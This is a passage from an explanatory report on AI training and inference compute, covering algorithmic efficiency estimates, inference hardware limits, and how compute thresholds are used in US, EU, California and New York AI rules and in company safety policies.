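If the exponents b₁ and b₂ are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so any figure for it must specify the scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. As Ho reports their results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Between those two points the gain grew roughly as C^0.42. Continuing at that rate to 10^23 FLOP gives:

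26 × (10^23 ÷ (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The paper's own extrapolation exceeds 20,000×, an average of 2.23× a year. It also includes the change from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's, which matters more at larger scales, and several smaller improvements that seem to help about equally at any scale.

That extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer runs about 10^18, on models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho, who thinks the result is important, calls the jump to 10^23 heroic and notes that the difference in slope might change with scale. Another version of the paper gives a total of 3,360×, about a sixth as much. Both versions attribute most of the gain to the transformer and Chinchilla's split, so that finding looks more reliable than the total.

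If the finding holds, some of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms was growth in compute. Steven Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would record another tenfold gain over those seven years, while one that used the 2018 transformer would record none.

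### Better data, and gains that do not multiply

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could have produced a gain of 10× a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, but their designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge. Developers have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered text, material written by experts and text generated by other models.

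The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, but the two datasets do differ greatly, since GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to and nanochat on selected educational text.

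Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to fit into the definition of effective compute. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, but the apparent gain of about 30× leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A company whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make a near-copy with less compute, but not to get a better model out of another 10^25 FLOP, although the definition implies that it could.

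Ho points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Data may explain this improvement, but the transformer's steeper slope can't, because an advantage that depends on scale should have grown little in that time. However, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast gains, and Ho isn't convinced by either explanation.

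Forecasters can also count the same improvement twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, a figure that included better ways of running models on the hardware. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, whose utilisation falls from 60 to 40 per cent because of the extra connections, and whose engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. Their 1.5-fold improvement is real, but anyone who estimates training compute from the larger number of chips at 60 per cent utilisation has already counted it.

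Vladimir Nesov objects that gains from different years often don't multiply. A filter that improves the training data for a small model may be useless for a larger one that needs all the text it can get. Multiplying every year's gain would then greatly overstate progress over a decade. One reply is that many improvements do last, including the transformer and Chinchilla's split. But improvements used at the same time can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes separately, the gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×.

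Effective compute is still useful for comparing methods that are close in time and scale, as long as the baseline is clear. A developer can train two models at the same scale, one with last year's methods and one with new methods, and measure how much compute the new methods save. Looser comparisons can also help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it scores much higher on the knowledge test MMLU. Ho infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. Extending such a rate over ten years, or to a scale nobody has tried, means also assuming that the gain doesn't change with compute and that each year's gain persists into the next.

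### Efficiency gains also take compute

Researchers need compute to find better methods, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. Their equation for the efficiency multiplier A and experimental compute E is:

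dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. When E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. Slower growth in compute therefore reduces effective compute in two ways, by making training runs smaller and by slowing progress in methods.

The paper applies this to time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. If growth in a company's R&D compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections at the time, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

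As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since methods are nearly constant within each family. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory requires. The comparison tests how compute affects capability, but not whether experiments limit the discovery of better methods. The faster rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index since late 2024, without a matching jump in training compute, also fits poorly with strict proportionality.

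The paper calls the assumption about experimental compute contestable. This assumption rules out in advance a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another quickly without much more hardware. Ho now considers such an explosion less likely, because the largest known efficiency gains seem to have required ever larger training runs, but doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find methods that help just as much at small scales, or make better training data.

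### Compute for running models

A developer trains a model once but uses compute every time someone runs it. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and running the model for T tokens, whether it reads or writes them, takes about 2NT. The two are equal when:

2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

A model that has processed three times its training tokens has used as much compute for inference as for training, whatever its size. For DeepSeek-V3, that point is about 44 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. A single model handling all of that traffic would process 44 trillion tokens in about ten hours. Google divides the work among models of different sizes, but a popular model can still pass this point soon after release. A model that processes long documents passes it even earlier, because the 2N estimate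 leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it.

Companies also use more inference compute on difficult problems. This test-time compute can go into one long chain of reasoning, which takes about 2N FLOP per extra token. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked problems and then controlled how long it reasoned. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they could block the ending and add the word "Wait" to extend it. Its score on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50 per cent without these extensions to 57 per cent with them, levelling off by about the sixth. The gain was only two more correct answers, so the experiment shows that extra reasoning can help but gives only a rough idea of how much.

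A developer can also have the model try the same problem many times. Bradley Brown and colleagues did this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) with a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs in one attempt and 56 per cent in at least one of 250 attempts. If it had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so some bugs must have been far harder for it than others. Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify a correct one, which in this case was a suite of software tests.

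Reinforcement learning for reasoning involves much of the same work as inference. The model generates many attempts, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, the same as when it answers a customer, but the compute counts as training because it changes the model. Test-time compute does not change the parameters, so the developer has to use it again on the next problem.

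Effective compute does not count inference compute. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had brought a roughly 10× efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. The estimate compares training compute, but part of the gain comes from inference compute, because those models write much longer answers. The longer answers also affect prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell more slowly from 2025 to 2026, by about 52 per cent a year. The price per completed task, however, had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

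Inference now takes a large share of the leading companies' hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still made up about a tenth of the R&D share, as in 2024, they took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's total compute.

The same dataset includes estimates of how much hardware each developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. OpenAI grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. By then Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is uncertain, because the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

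### Why FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference capacity

Measuring compute by arithmetic speed suits training better than inference. When a language model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel, which keeps the chips busy calculating. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results from the earlier text.

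Epoch AI estimated response times for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For one user with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the arithmetic would take about 1.5 milliseconds at the chips' peak speed, while moving the data would take about 869 milliseconds. Serving more users together reduces the data moved per user, because the chips can fetch the parameters once for everyone. At about 870 users, the arithmetic and the data movement each take about 1.3 seconds, and beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer. With 25,000-token prompts, this happens at about 130 users.

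A chip with more FLOP/s may therefore be no faster at generating text. A rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips does 4-bit arithmetic 50 per cent faster than a GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth, so it takes just as long to fetch the parameters. It does have more memory, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that memory capacity can limit AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, even when neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth is fully in use.

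Large models also run across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results. To match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI had to assume that the chips achieved 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure accounts for time spent sending data between chips. With these corrections, the world's stock of GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

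Even on one kind of machine, inference speed depends on how many people are using it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced only 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Using the index and data on chip sales, Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in one year, while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6× (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Scaling up the correct starting capacity by the growth in 8-bit FLOP/s would therefore have given little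 more than half the true figure at the end of the year.

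## Compute thresholds in AI law and company policy

Governments regulate AI through compute mainly by restricting who can obtain advanced chips and by imposing duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Supporters use much the same argument for both, but some of its premises are about chips and others about operations.

### The argument for governing compute

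Lennart Heim suggested in *Transformative AI and Compute* that compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument at length. It starts from the importance of compute, in the sense of operations performed. Other things being equal, more training compute makes a model more capable, and more inference compute usually means that more people are using it.

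The second premise is that compute, here meaning hardware, is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that needs that much power is hard to hide. But finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. For that, the owner would have to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two customers can't use the same processing time at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. This premise again depends on "compute" meaning hardware, and so does the next premise, that a few firms supply the chips. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU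 design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines TSMC depended on.

The remaining premise, that compute is quantifiable, holds whether "compute" means hardware or the operations used in training. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and a developer can count the operations in a training run. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote and point out that a law can cover models based on their training totals without controlling any hardware.

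A government can therefore find chips and withhold them, but it can only count operations, usually from the developer's own records. Once a run is over, only the model is left to seize. The two senses of "compute" are still connected, because a stock of chips limits how many operations its owner can perform in a given time. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim said that a cloud company normally sees only how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. That is enough to notice a very large run, since 10^26 FLOP would take about 83 million GPU-hours at the rate DeepSeek's chips achieved.

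Most regulation applies to how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use are not enough for AI. Running a single copy of a finished model takes relatively little hardware, they argue, so a regulator could not find every copy, and thieves who stole a model would not follow the rules for using it. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware in one place, so it is easier to detect. The argument is strongest for models that would be dangerous even if only a few people misused them. It gives less reason to regulate training when the harm comes from a particular use, such as a biased hiring tool.

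### What the laws count

The United States adopted a threshold first, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to share their security measures and the results of safety tests. The order also set a threshold for speed, covering computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

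President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3, released a month later, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The order's main threshold may therefore never have covered a released model, although companies also had to report plans for large training runs.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to elicit harmful behavior), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

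The EU AI Act counts compute cumulatively, and its explanatory preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation if they happen before deployment. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation also covers any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so a literal reading would count copying a number, which engineers normally leave out.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design, with a margin of error of 30 per cent. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 differ by about a quarter, which would fit within that margin, and all of them are below 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model exactly at the EU threshold, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the whole pre-training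 of DeepSeek-V3 and far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. All developers of models above the threshold have some reporting duties. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, large developers must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers.

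New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 removed the dollar test and adopted California's approach. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Polk, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents.

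| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning | not specified | counts | counts | counts |
| Making synthetic data | not specified | counts | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Use by customers | does not count | does not count | does not count | does not count |
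| Status in December 2026 | revoked | in force | in force | starts January 2027 |

Training compute totals can include inference when it is part of training, as in reinforcement learning, which California counts. EU and California rules differ more over synthetic data. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate text and 9 × 10^25 to train a model on it, the EU's method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but the training alone is below California's limit of 10^26.

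### A threshold for chips

The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, limits computing capacity and sets no threshold for the total compute used to train a model. Earlier export controls covered shipments of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using these rentals to circumvent the controls. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's official term for artificial intelligence.

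The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence before supplying chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries a "significant" volume of computing power. The Commerce Department decides applications case by case. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, but otherwise covers computing power that could be used to train or run models.

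Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 the result is the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Because the measure multiplies operations by their precision in bits, a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score, although its FLOP count doubles.

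At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, 760 H100s would take about five months to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 and about twelve years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to much smaller operations than California's law does. It also applies before any training has happened and doesn't depend on a developer's account of how a model was made. It is less selective, though, since the 760 chips could be running a translation service instead. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies to capacity spread across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Without that provision, a company could stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites.

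### Effective compute in company policies

Three leading AI companies once planned to use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in its first policy, from the same year, and Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, because a model can improve without much more training compute.

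How often a company reaches such a trigger depends on how fast effective compute grows. At Anson Ho's best guess of 50× a year, a fourfold increase takes a little over four months. It takes about seven months at 10×, the low end of Ho's range, and about three at 250×, the high end. A company knows its own methods better than outsiders do, but it still has to choose a baseline and a way to measure the gain, and outsiders could hardly check the result.

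Later policies rely less on multiples of compute. OpenAI's April 2025 revision requires tests for every frontier model the company plans to release, and for smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large improvements. Google DeepMind moved in 2025 to regular testing, with extra tests when a model seems far more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger, alongside a limit of six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, centers on risk reports that the company issues every few months. These companies can test their models directly whenever they like, so they have less need than governments for a proxy for a model's abilities.

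### Models that a threshold misses

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were likely to fail to reduce risk. Training compute is a poor guide to a model's overall performance and a worse one to which specific abilities will appear at a given scale. Risk is even harder to predict from compute, because it also depends on the training data, safeguards and who uses the model. Hooker recommended updating thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

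Distillation is an obvious difficulty. Suppose a model with 300 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them:

generating the text: 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Under the EU's method, the developer adds the two amounts of compute, but the total of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP is less than a tenth of the threshold. The preamble mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generated it, though that training might have taken 10^26 FLOP.

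New York's original RAISE Act partly addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would still not have covered the small model in the example. It would have covered large distilled models, but the amendment of March 2026 removed it.

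The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2025 analysis of inference scaling that a threshold works only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do once it is released. But a user can get better results from a model below the threshold by spending more compute on inference, either by letting the model reason for longer or, as in the experiment on software bugs described earlier, by having it try many times.

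Legislators could not easily fix this by adding inference to the total. Most of the added compute would come from harmless questions, while one user's attempt at something dangerous would add very little. A million tokens of reasoning from DeepSeek-V3 take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or one part in 45 million of its pre-training compute. But Ord distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training, when a developer can feed the results of long reasoning back into a model. Laws that count synthetic data and reinforcement learning cover at least part of the inference used in training.

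A specialised biology model can be risky with still less compute. The Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model of DNA, in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, around 2 per cent of California's threshold. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. A version trained on those genomes could have been more dangerous with almost the same amount of compute.

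Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded about twentyfold. The newer state laws have no equivalent. California's definition requires a model to be "designed for generality of output", so even a biology model trained with 10^27 operations could fall outside it. The EU's systemic-risk rules also apply only to general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities as one of the limits of compute governance.

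### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to such criticisms in 2024 by proposing a narrower role for the threshold. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine which safety measures a model needs. They argued that regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then evaluate those models directly. Compute suits that first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts, at little cost, and an outsider can check it to some extent. Capability tests are more informative, but they require a finished or partly finished model, and running the full set on every small model would be wasteful.

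This reply works for a harmless model above the threshold. Its developer does some extra paperwork and testing, which is a small burden for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The reply doesn't work for a dangerous model below the threshold, because only models above it are evaluated. The EU partly addresses this by giving the Commission the power to designate models. *California SB 53* (2025) instead acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws.

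The filter also lets through more models every year. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It extrapolated the size of the largest training run and the number of new models, and assumed that compute would remain distributed among models roughly as before:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
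| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI counted a base model and its later variants as one, so a regulator that treats each variant separately would have more models to examine. But companies may be making strong models with less compute than the forecast implies. If Sam McCandlish is right about Anthropic's training compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not meet California's definition of a frontier model, although they were among the best available. A single larger model would still make Anthropic a frontier developer, but some duties apply to each frontier model separately.

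A regulator could raise the compute threshold to keep the number of models it covers manageable. The threshold would have to rise about fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a threshold meant to catch the same capability would have to fall at the same rate. After three years, the first policy would make the threshold about 125 times higher and the second would make it 27 times lower.

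The case for raising the threshold is that companies with the most compute usually develop dangerous new capabilities first. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* summarizes the reasoning in work by Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown. Greater efficiency helps others recreate a capability, but it also helps the largest developers make better models. Regulators could then learn about a danger from the leaders before it spreads, though they would need other ways to deal with the later copies. Heim and the host Rob Wiblin expected compute governance to work for perhaps only a decade or two, after which a home computer might be able to train a model that once needed a supercomputer.

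### Who owns the compute

The small number of suppliers makes chips easier to control but also creates market power. In their primer for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West argue that the high cost and scarcity of compute help concentrate the AI industry in a few companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to AI developers and also compete with them or invest in them. A start-up that trains a model on rented chips therefore depends on a possible rival for its most important input. Vipra and Myers West favour competition policy remedies, including separating parts of these businesses.

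A training run of 10^26 operations counts the same toward a FLOP threshold whether the developer owns the chips or rents them from a competitor, and the total doesn't show who could cut off the supply. Strict control of chips could strengthen the incumbents, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own approach. They recommend exempting small-scale computing.

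The revenue test in California and New York spares smaller developers the heaviest duties, but it does not give them access to chips. To widen access, SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster might not reduce dependence on the large cloud companies if it rented its capacity from them.
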